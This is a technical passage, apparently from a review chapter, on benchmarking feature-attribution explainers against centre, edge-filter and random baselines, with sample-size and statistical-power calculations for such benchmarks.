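|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 69.6% | 42.4% | 27.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5% | 44.2% | 30.7% | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.9% | 53.0% | 39.1% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 56.9% | 37.7% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The gradient scores 76.3% on VOC, only about a fifth of the way from the score for always pointing at the image's centre to a perfect score. Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation, scores lower than this centre baseline.

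The centre's scores in the two experiments are within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but deconvolution scored 75.5% with VGG16 in 2016 and 67.5% in 2019. This eight-point difference between implementations is larger than deconvolution's six-point lead over the centre in 2016. Small choices can affect these scores. For instance, Zhang and colleagues report that blurring the deconvolution maps helped slightly.

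An explainer that beats the centre baseline doesn't necessarily use what the model has learned. Guided Backpropagation beats this baseline on both collections, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely changed when they randomised a network's weights.

A centred blob also does well when the task is to draw a box around the object. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) compared six methods that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. The oldest, CAM, is the forerunner of Grad-CAM. It scored 63.5% on the large photo collection ImageNet and 68.8% on a collection of bird photographs, while the blob scored 52.5% and 59.7%. If the scores are rescaled so that the blob gets 0 and a perfect method gets 1, CAM gets 0.23 on both collections. With equal tuning, none of the five newer methods improved on CAM's overall average by more than 0.2 points.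 On the bird photographs, 66% of training runs with randomly chosen settings did worse than the blob.

To make a blob for an image of $M \times M$ pixels, *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ the value

$$C_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-c)^2 + (j-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad c = \frac{M-1}{2}$$

with $M = 224$ and $\sigma = M/4$. The width $\sigma$ makes no difference in the pointing game, where only the brightest point counts. In theory it makes no difference to boxes either, because some brightness threshold will produce a centred box of any size. In practice, evaluators try a fixed list of thresholds, so each width offers a different set of boxes and gets a different score. Width matters even more if the metric is the share of attribution inside a region, because a narrow blob puts nearly all of its attribution in a few pixels.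 Evaluators should report the width, or try several.

### Edge filters and raw pixels

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) compared sixteen explainers with four baselines that don't use the model: random noise, the input image itself, and two edge filters. The Sobel filter measures how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel. The Laplace filter measures how quickly that rate changes. Its simplest version adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, so it gives zero wherever brightness is constant or changes steadily.

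The images are 64 by 64 pixels, which makes 4,096 candidates per case. Each contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. The pixels of the shapes are the planted ground truth, and a model has to sort the images into two classes. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** each image has a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are the same, but they scale the background's brightness instead of adding to it.
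- **Moving shapes:** the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- **XOR:** every image has both shapes, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both added to the background or both subtracted from it) or opposite signs.

Each task has three backgrounds: pure noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs. Clark and colleagues trained a plain multi-layer neural network and a convolutional one on every task, and a linear model on the linear task. They strengthened the shapes until accuracy averaged at least 80%, and they scored explanations only for images the models classified correctly.

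One of their metrics is the share of attribution that falls on the shapes. On the linear task, both possible positions count as correct, so two shapes of four 8-by-8 blocks cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, and random noise would score at least 12.5%. On moving shapes, which use smaller blocks, it would score at least 1.6%. The exact values are higher because blurred edges enlarge the shapes. Another metric, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how far the attribution would have to move to cover the shapes exactly, so an explainer loses little if it misses a shape by a pixel or two.

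The explainers did worst against the baselines on smoothed backgrounds. On moving shapes, the Laplace filter had the best earth mover's score for the plain network, ahead of every explainer that works with that network, including LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and several versions of SHAP. Its score was close to the best for the convolutional network. On XOR, it beat nearly all the explainers. No explainer was best on every task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which try to separate signal from noise inside the network, were the strongest explainers on XOR but did worse when the shapes moved. LIME often failed to produce a meaningful map for any of the models.

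The models had learned these tasks, with accuracies of 99.5% to 100%. The edge filter probably did well because smoothing removes sharp edges from the background but not from the shapes. The shapes were also prominent. Their weight when mixed with smoothed backgrounds was 0.375 for moving shapes and 0.1 for XOR, but only 0.02 for the linear task. Clark and colleagues warn that shapes this visible may be unrealistic.

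Scores are also low because XAI-TRIS penalizes attribution to suppressor variables, a choice that is open to dispute. A suppressor has no relationship to the label but helps the model cancel noise. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + n$, and a background pixel contains only the noise, $x_2 = n$. A model can recover the signal exactly by computing $x_1 - x_2$, which makes $x_2$ a suppressor. Smoothing creates many such pixels in XAI-TRIS, and any attribution they receive counts as an error. This is reasonable if the user wants to know which pixels carry information about the label. But the model does use $x_2$, with a weight as large as that of $x_1$, so an explainer that highlights $x_2$ describes the model correctly. Losing to an edge filter on these tasks therefore doesn't prove that an explainer misrepresents the model.

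Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied a similar question using photographs. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third, no image did. The networks from the first setting clearly relied on the watermark, since their AUROC was 0.92 on images like those they were trained on but 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes.

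They then explained every network's predictions on test images with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, deconvolution, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. For all five methods, the watermark's presence accounted for more than 45% of the variation in attribution to its area, while whether it had been a clue in training accounted for at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a Laplace filter.

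A network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one, so some of the attribution to the watermark could be accurate. The AUROC of the networks from the third setting dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 on the images where dogs usually had the watermark. But this can't easily explain why attributions were so similar for networks that relied on the watermark and networks that didn't. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted would have learned little about whether the network relied on it.

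The raw input is a useful baseline because several explainers multiply by feature values. Clark and colleagues found that the watermark received much less attribution when they encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. On a benchmark where the correct features are bright, an explainer could score well partly because bright pixels are encoded as large numbers.

### Random rankings in removal tests

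Removal tests can make random rankings look good because even a random deletion produces an unfamiliar image that may confuse the model. Redundancy can also make a correct ranking look worse than it is, as in the loan model that refuses applicants for either high debt or many recent applications.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. This reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and the original network's accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

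Their test, ROAR, therefore retrains the network after each deletion. For each explainer, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, deleted the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trained five new networks. A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels, where higher accuracy is better. The table shows the results for ImageNet and for Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs on which networks trained on the unmodified images reach 66.65% accuracy.

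| | ImageNet, top 90% deleted | Birdsnap, top 90% deleted | ImageNet, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 63.6% | 37.2% |
| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 65.8% | 44.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 67.6% | 57.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 62.6% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 63.3% | 55.3% |

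In the deletion test, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random at nearly every level of deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, did far better than random, as did a similar method called VarGrad. Ordinary SmoothGrad usually did worse than random.

In the test that keeps pixels, by contrast, Integrated Gradients beats the random baseline by 25 points on Birdsnap, and SmoothGrad-Squared is no better than random on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues consider this test less useful because most explainers score within a narrow range.

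Together, the two tests suggest a problem with how the pixels were ranked. On Birdsnap, networks reached 62.6% accuracy using only the top tenth of pixels according to Integrated Gradients, 60.3% using only the bottom tenth, and about 38% using a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking therefore seem to contain useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues ranked positive attributions above negative ones, so the bottom tenth contains the most strongly negative pixels, which may matter as much as the most positive. When they ranked by squared attributions instead, the three explainers did slightly better than random. So "worse than random" applies to the signed rankings, and users who look at absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, would get a better result.

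The pattern of deletions may also reveal information about the image. If an explainer's top pixels trace a bird's outline, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognise, whereas random deletion does not. This would help to explain why deleting the edges found by the Sobel filter reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random.

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with sixteen features. Four contain a weak signal, and all sixteen share a strong source of noise. The worst possible ranking puts the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly as these are deleted, which makes the ranking look good, whereas with retraining, accuracy holds until all twelve are gone. But the twelve features are suppressors, and deleting them hurts the original model because it uses them to cancel the shared noise. ROAR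 correctly shows that they contain no information about the label, but an explainer that ranked them highly could still describe the original model accurately.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the small images of CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and three other methods did much better. The smoothest maps did best, and blurring another method's maps brought it level with them. Removing pixels according to a smooth map deletes whole regions, which leaves fewer neighbouring pixels from which to infer the missing ones. Comparing a smooth map with pixel-by-pixel noise is therefore unfair, and evaluators should add a random baseline blurred to the same degree.

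### Random rankings on unfamiliar text

*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* reports removal tests on text from a different source than the training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained the language model BERT on six collections of film, business and product reviews to judge whether a review was positive or negative. They tested each model on its own collection and on two others, using five explainers and a random ranking of the words.

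Their versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency use a blank text as the reference point. Let $D$ be the drop in the model's confidence when the whole text is blank. Comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting the top-ranked words, divided by $D$. Sufficiency is $1 - K/D$, where $K$ is the drop after keeping only those words. Higher is better for both. A random ranking scored between 0.12 and 0.41, so a score of zero is well below chance.

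Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to get worse on unfamiliar text, but the scores often rose. For a model trained on long film reviews from IMDB, the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients was 0.24 on IMDB and 0.33 on single sentences from another film-review collection. The score for a random ranking rose more, from 0.16 to 0.27, so the difference between Integrated Gradients and random shrank from 0.08 to 0.06.

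In the published scores, given to two decimal places, the random ranking matches or beats the explainer in 18 of 120 comparisons on unfamiliar text. Half of these involve DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with a reference value, and five involve plain attention weights. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on groceries, random ranking scored 0.27 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.22 for attention, 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.27 for gradient times input. Random ranking also matches or beats the explainer in 6 of 60 comparisons on familiar text, so unfamiliar text isn't the only cause. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients beat random ranking every time, usually by a wide margin.

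### The choice of fill value

Explainer rankings on deletion tests also depend on the fill value, which replaces the deleted features. *Back to the Baseline*, posted in December 2025, showed this by scoring more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs using eleven fill values, including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and local averages.

The fill value matters even in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing feature $i$ with zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the output, so the best ranking is by gradient times input. Adding random noise to the feature instead changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise, regardless of the feature's value. With weights of 3 and 1 and feature values of 0.1 and 2, filling with zero changes the output by 0.3 for the first feature and 2 for the second. Adding noise with a mean of ½ changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, which reverses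 the ranking. The paper proves that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the optimal methods for zero filling, and that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for added noise.

Insertion tests, which start from a fully filled image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, gave more stable rankings. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so the stability may reflect how the network handles strange images more than it reflects the explainers. Deletion tests showed the opposite pattern. The fill values that removed the most information tended to produce the strangest images, and networks often predicted a class confidently even when the whole image was filler.

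The score of a random ranking also depends on the fill value, so evaluators should measure it separately for each fill value and be wary of any explainer that beats the random ranking with only some of them.

### Comparing an explanation with its reverse

A single random ranking is a noisy reference point, and averaging many is expensive when each one requires running the model repeatedly. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, propose a cheaper comparison called the Quality Gap Estimate (QGE). It scores the explanation, scores the same explanation with its ranking reversed, and subtracts:

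$$\mathrm{QGE}(e) = q(e) - q(e_{\mathrm{inv}})$$

Here $q$ can be any metric that scores a set of attributions. To reverse a ranking, the method gives the largest attribution to the feature that had the smallest, and so on. For example, $(0.1, -0.1, 9, 4)$ becomes $(4, 9, -0.1, 0.1)$.

Suppose three features contribute 6, 3 and 0 to a model's output, and the metric restores them in ranked order and averages the output over all four steps. The correct ranking gives outputs of 0, 6, 9 and 9, which average 6. The reverse gives 0, 0, 3 and 9, which average 3, so the QGE, the difference between the two scores, is 3. A ranking that swaps the top two features scores 5.25 and its reverse scores 3.75, so the QGE is 1.5. The average score over all six possible rankings is 4.5, and in both cases the QGE is twice the ranking's distance from that average. This holds whenever the features' contributions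 add up, because every ranking and its reverse then have the same total score (here, 9). When features interact, as they do in most neural networks, the QGE only approximates twice that distance.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested the approximation by scoring every possible ranking on two small datasets, Glass (nine features, 362,880 rankings) and Avila (ten features, 3,628,800 rankings). They trained a neural network on each dataset and explained its predictions for five inputs. They then measured how well the QGE preserved the order of the original scores, using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation was 0.74 on Glass and 0.70 on Avila, where 0.70 means that 85% of pairs kept their order. The QGE needs only one extra evaluation, while subtracting the average of several random rankings took more than six random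 draws to do as well.

This comparison is somewhat unfavourable to random baselines, because each explanation had its own random draws. If an evaluator uses the same draws for every explanation of an input, the baseline subtracts the same amount from every score and leaves their order unchanged. The QGE's advantage is therefore greatest when there is only one explanation per input, or when sharing draws is impractical.

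The advantage also varies with the metric and the data. On ImageNet, the QGE improved the correlation by 0.11 to 0.15 over a single random draw when the features were blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they were single pixels. It made almost no difference for faithfulness correlation, a metric that gives unstable results even when repeated on the same input.

The QGE can replace the random baseline but not the others. In the pointing game, a centred blob hits the object 69.5% of the time on VOC. Its reverse is brightest in the corners, where it would rarely hit anything. The blob would therefore get a high QGE without using the model.

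## Deciding how large a benchmark must be

If a benchmark has few test cases, a random explainer can score well above chance by luck. Adding cases doesn't change the chance score, but a random explainer's score will usually be closer to it.

### Test cases and lucky scores

Suppose a benchmark counts each case as a hit or a miss, and a random explainer makes a fresh guess every time. If the chance score is $p$ and there are $n$ cases, the standard error of the hit rate, which is its typical distance from the chance score, is

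$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the loan example, a random explainer selects at least one correct feature 70% of the time. The standard error of that rate is 10 percentage points with 20 cases and 1.4 points with 1,000.

Luck matters more when someone tries several explainers and reports the best one. The table gives the expected score of the best of ten random explainers for the loan example and for a 100-feature benchmark where the chance of a hit is 4%.

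| Test cases | Standard error, 70% chance | Best of ten, 70% chance | Standard error, 4% chance | Best of ten, 4% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 85% | 4.4 points | 12% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 77% | 2.0 points | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 72% | 0.6 points | 5% |

A hit rate of 85% in the loan example corresponds to a chance-corrected score of 0.50, the score of an explainer that finds the answer in half the cases and guesses in the rest. On the 100-feature benchmark, picking the best of ten on 20 cases gives a corrected score of only 0.08.

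This kind of selection happens whenever a researcher tries ten noise levels for SmoothGrad, or ten baselines for Integrated Gradients, and keeps the one that scores best on the test cases. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, worked out how to allow for it in a different field, language-model classification, where researchers often try many prompts and report the most accurate. They compare the winning prompt with the best of $t$ random classifiers instead of with a single one. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one random classifier gets at most $k$ of the $n$ examples right. The best of $t$ gets at most $k$ right only if all of them do, which has probability $F(k)^t$. The expected accuracy of the best one is therefore

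$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

On a task with two possible labels and 100 examples, ten tries raise the random baseline from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 examples, raising it that far takes more than 10,000 tries.

Yauney and Mimno applied this stronger baseline to six language models of about seven billion parameters on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts each time. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance score in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it didn't beat the stronger baseline.

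The same formula works for explainers if the metric scores each case as a hit or a miss and every case has the same chance score. The formula may be too strict, because ten settings of one explainer tend to produce similar explanations and so give fewer than ten independent chances of a high score by luck. A simpler remedy is to test the winner again on fresh cases. A random explainer that won with 85% would be expected to score 70% the second time.

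### How many cases it takes to beat chance

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. A study with less than 80% power is commonly considered underpowered. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments are widespread in language research.

To detect that an explainer's true hit rate is $p_1$ when the chance score is $p_0$, a benchmark needs roughly this many cases:

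$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

With a two-sided test at the 5% level (z = 1.96) and 80% power (z = 0.84), detecting a five-percentage-point advantage over chance takes about 640 cases when chance is 70% and about 160 when it is 4%.

This comparison understates how many more cases a benchmark needs when its chance score is high, because beating chance by five points then requires a better explainer. Suppose an explainer reliably finds the answer in one case out of six and guesses in the rest. With a chance score of 70%, its hit rate is 75%, and detecting the difference takes 640 cases. With a chance score of 4%, its hit rate is 20%, and fewer than 30 cases are enough. Guessing alone would have produced most of the hits on the easier benchmark, so each case provides little evidence.

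### Comparing explainers with each other

The calculation above treats the chance score as exactly known, but when two explainers are compared, both scores are uncertain. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a sample-size formula for this situation. For hit rates of 70% and 75%, this kind of formula gives about 1,250 cases per explainer if the two are tested on different cases.

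A benchmark usually needs far fewer cases if both explainers run on the same ones. The comparison then averages the difference between their scores on each case, which is 1, 0 or −1. If only the better explainer is right in 7% of cases and only the worse one in 2%, the difference is still five points, but the explainers agree on the other 91% of cases, and the difficulty of those cases cancels out. About 280 cases are then enough. The saving depends on how often the explainers agree. If their correct answers were unrelated, they would disagree on 40% of cases and pairing would save almost nothing.

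*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors when comparing language models. Attribution scores are often not binary, so researchers tend to use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) applied this test to several explainers. XRAI, a method that ranks whole regions of an image, beat LIME (p ≈ $2 \times 10^{-17}$). Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients did not differ significantly (p = 0.156).

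With enough images, a test will detect almost any difference, so a p-value that small doesn't mean XRAI is much better. The effect size was only 0.039.

When a benchmark compares many explainers, some pairs will differ significantly by chance. Ten explainers form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false discoveries on average. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* used Holm's procedure to guard against this, and *evalci* offers it. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explainers for models that read documents, found that many of the differences in its rankings were not statistically significant.

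Researchers can also estimate how many cases they need from data they already have. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) did this for five studies in which language models stood in for human raters of explanations. It drew 10,000 random resamples of each size from the existing ratings and checked how often they ordered pairs of explainers the same way as the full data. On average, 93.4% of pairs kept their order with 100 samples and 96.7% with 300. These figures measure agreement with the ranking from the full data, so any bias in that ranking would carry over to the resamples.

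### Why one trained model is not enough

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but cases from the same trained model rarely are. The extreme example is an explainer that always gives the same answer, because for any given model it scores a hit on every loan applicant or on none. If 10,000 applicants are split across 20 models, each of which relies on a randomly chosen pair of features, the standard error of this explainer's hit rate is 10 percentage points, the same as for 20 independent cases.

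Most explainers are less extreme. If the scores of two cases from the same model have correlation $\rho$, and there are $m$ cases per model and $N$ cases in total, the benchmark is worth about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With a correlation of only 0.05, ten models with 1,000 cases each are worth about 196 independent cases. A hundred models with 100 cases each are worth about 1,700, although the total is 10,000 both times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which allow for correlations of this kind, and benchmark designers could apply them with each trained model as a cluster.

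Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) show in *XAI-Units* how large the variation between models can be. One experiment used images of shapes on textured backgrounds, where certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds. They trained five convolutional networks from different random starting weights and measured the share of attribution that fell on the shape, using about 300 test images.

| Explainer | Average share on the shape | Standard deviation between networks |
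|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.531 | 0.215 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.522 | 0.241 |
| Gradient times input | 0.497 | 0.209 |

The explainers' scores differ by at most 0.034, while the same explainer's score typically varies by more than 0.2 from one network to the next. Even with unlimited test images, the standard error of an average over five networks would be about 0.1, so the table can't establish which explainer is best. Comparing the explainers on each network and averaging the five differences might show which is best, because the explainers' scores may rise and fall together across networks.

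Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between the networks. They could classify images by the background as well as by the shape, and they may have differed in how much they relied on each. If so, a faithful explainer should give different results for different networks, and its average score would depend on which networks the benchmark includes.

Few studies of explainers have tested many networks. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) lists the settings of earlier work, and several of the best-known papers tested one to three networks. Zhou and colleagues trained an unusually large number, 100, for their bird experiments.

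### Too many possible explanations

A large candidate set makes guessing harder, but under some metrics it also gives even a perfect explainer a low score. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, study consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. If an explainer gives "high debt" to explain one refusal, other applicants with that explanation should be refused too.

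To estimate consistency, Dasgupta and colleagues go through the test cases one at a time. For each case, they find the other cases with the same explanation and compute the fraction that have the same prediction. If no other case has that explanation, there is nothing to compare, and the case counts as zero. They prove that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

$$\frac{4}{n} + \left(\sum_j p_j\, e^{-(n-1)p_j}\right)^2$$

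where $p_j$ is the share of inputs that receive explanation $j$. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from explanations that appear only once in the sample. If there are $K$ equally common explanations, the sum in brackets is $e^{-(n-1)/K}$, which stays close to 1 until the number of cases is comparable to $K$.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with decision trees, which classify an input by asking yes-or-no questions until they reach an endpoint, called a leaf. The explanation is the list of conditions on the path to that leaf. Each tree served as both the model and its own explanation, so the true consistency was exactly 1. They trained six trees on the Adult Income dataset, with between 64 and 2,048 leaves. For the smallest tree, the estimate was accurate with very few samples. For the largest, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples.

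These results fit the theory well. With 2,048 equally common leaves and 4,300 samples, about 12% of the samples would be alone in their leaf, which gives an expected estimate of 0.88. With 64 equally common leaves, about 150 samples would be enough for an expected estimate of 0.9.

Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, and compared four explainers that highlight words. Highlighting the word with the largest weight scored 0.69 for consistency, always highlighting the first word scored 0.37, and highlighting every word scored 0.0. The true consistency of highlighting every word is 1, because this model must make the same prediction for two reviews with identical words. It scored 0.0 because no two reviews in the test samples had the same words. Someone who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that it was worse than always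 highlighting the first word, which ignores the model.

More data doesn't always help. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when explanations never repeat, an explainer with a consistency of 1 and another with a consistency of 0.5 can produce identical explanations on every finite sample, so no estimator could tell them apart.

Grouping similar explanations is a partial solution. SHAP is perfectly consistent in theory, because its attributions add up to the model's output apart from a constant. But on Adult Income its estimated consistency was only 0.02, because almost every person got a slightly different set of numbers. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left it at 0.0, and keeping only the signs of the attributions raised it to 0.33. However, the score then measures the consistency of the simplified explanations, which contain less information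 than the ones users would see.

This problem affects metrics that compare test cases with each other. With planted ground truth, each case has its own correct answer, so a benchmark can have a large candidate set without needing repeated explanations.

### Do metrics rank explainers the same way on every image?

An average over thousands of images can be precise without being a good guide to any one of them. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested how consistently three metrics rank explainers from image to image. They used all 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and one convolutional network with 86% accuracy on them. The explainers were the size of the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), with a Sobel edge filter as a baseline.

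Two of the metrics delete up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels and average the drop in the network's confidence. One deletes the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large drop is good, while the other starts with the lowest-ranked, so a small drop is good. The third metric, faithfulness, deletes pixels one at a time and correlates the drops with the pixels' attributions. Tomsett and colleagues ran each metric with two replacements for the deleted pixels, the average colour and random colours.

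They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether different raters give similar ratings. Here, each image acts as a rater that ranks the explainers:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

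| Metric | Fill | Alpha with edge filter | Alpha without edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | Average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Highest-ranked first | Random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Lowest-ranked first | Average colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Lowest-ranked first | Random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | Average colour | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Faithfulness | Random colours | 0.10 | 0.09 |

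The deletion scores in the table are for 100 deleted pixels. The highest value is 0.48, well below 0.65, and it drops to 0.37 without the edge filter, which ranked near the bottom on most images.

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are an unreliable guide to how explainers will perform on new images. This is true of individual images, but the average over many images can still be reliable. If one explainer beats another on 55% of images, 10,000 images are more than enough to show that it is better on average, but someone who chooses it for a single image still has a 45% chance of choosing the worse explainer for that image. A larger sample makes the average more precise without making the ranking of explainers more consistent from image to image. Deleting more pixels did improve consistency in one case, raising alpha from 0.29 at 20 pixels to 0.48 at 100 when the highest-ranked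 pixels were deleted first.

A larger sample also can't settle a disagreement between metrics. When pixels were replaced with the average colour, gradient times input was the best explainer if the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, and the worst if the lowest-ranked were replaced first. The edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best in the second test. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that both give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and that replacing these areas with the average colour removes little useful information. Ranking pixels by signed score also worsened the result for gradient times input, because the test replaced the most negative pixels first. Signed ranking worsened the results of several explainers in ROAR too.

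These results come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them to illustrate that metrics can be unreliable, and recommend that users repeat the checks on their own models.

### From simple benchmarks to harder ones

Small benchmarks take little computation to run. In *SVEA*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis built one from MNIST-1D, a dataset that represents the digits 0 to 9 as short one-dimensional patterns. Each input has 40 points, most of them noise. The network has only 13,960 adjustable weights, so training it doesn't require a graphics processor.

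The SVEA test keeps a window of 12 points around the highest attribution and discards the rest. A linear classifier then learns to recognise the digits from the windows alone, which takes about 18 seconds. A good explainer should find the part of the signal that contains the digit. The classifier's accuracy was 29.7% on the full inputs, 32.7% with windows chosen by the gradient, 47.6% with Grad-CAM, 65.1% with Integrated Gradients, and 66.4% with RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes.

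Sattarzadeh and colleagues didn't include a random explainer, so it is hard to say how good these scores are. A 12-point window has only 29 possible positions. If the digit's pattern is eight points long and lies near the middle, five of those positions contain all of it, and many more contain part of it. A centred window could also do well if the patterns tend to lie near the middle. The difference between RISE and Integrated Gradients is too small to rank them, since with 1,000 test inputs the standard error of an unpaired difference is about two points. The comparison also uses only one trained network, although it would be easy to train hundreds of this size.

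Sattarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may change at larger scales. RISE tends to spread its attributions over the whole image when there are many pixels, and Integrated Gradients did poorly on large images in earlier studies they cite.

XAI-Units makes a different case for simple benchmarks. It is modelled on unit tests, which programmers write to check one piece of code at a time. Lee and colleagues built each neural network by hand to have one known behaviour, such as two features cancelling each other out. The software generates matching data, so users can vary the size of the test. In the published experiments, most tests had ten features and all had 1,000 test cases.

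When an explainer fails a test this simple, the cause is usually easy to find. In one test, the output depends on features whose value is zero. Gradient times input, which always gives such features zero attribution, had an error of 11.9, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had no error. In another test, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 when it should have had almost none. Lee and colleagues traced this to a discrepancy between the original method and its implementation in Captum, a popular software library, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. On a large photograph collection, the same fault could have been mistaken for an ordinary low score.

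Success on one simple test is much weaker evidence that an explainer is accurate. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had no error on a test in which one feature changes the weight of another, while an approximation of Shapley values had an error of 0.073. On a test with features that cancel out, the Shapley approximation did better, with an error of 0.055 compared with 0.175 for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Both tests are small, and which explainer is more accurate depends on how the model behaves.

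Rankings also change between real datasets. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested 14 explainers on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. On the smallest images, 28 by 28 pixels, most explainers beat a random baseline on nearly every metric. On larger images, the results depended much more on the metric. The study also compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a slower method that averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several reference images. On most metrics, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs, but DeepLIFT scored better on most of MNIST's handwritten digits.

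Image size may not have caused the change, because the networks also differed. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, while the ImageNet network was a much deeper ResNet-18.

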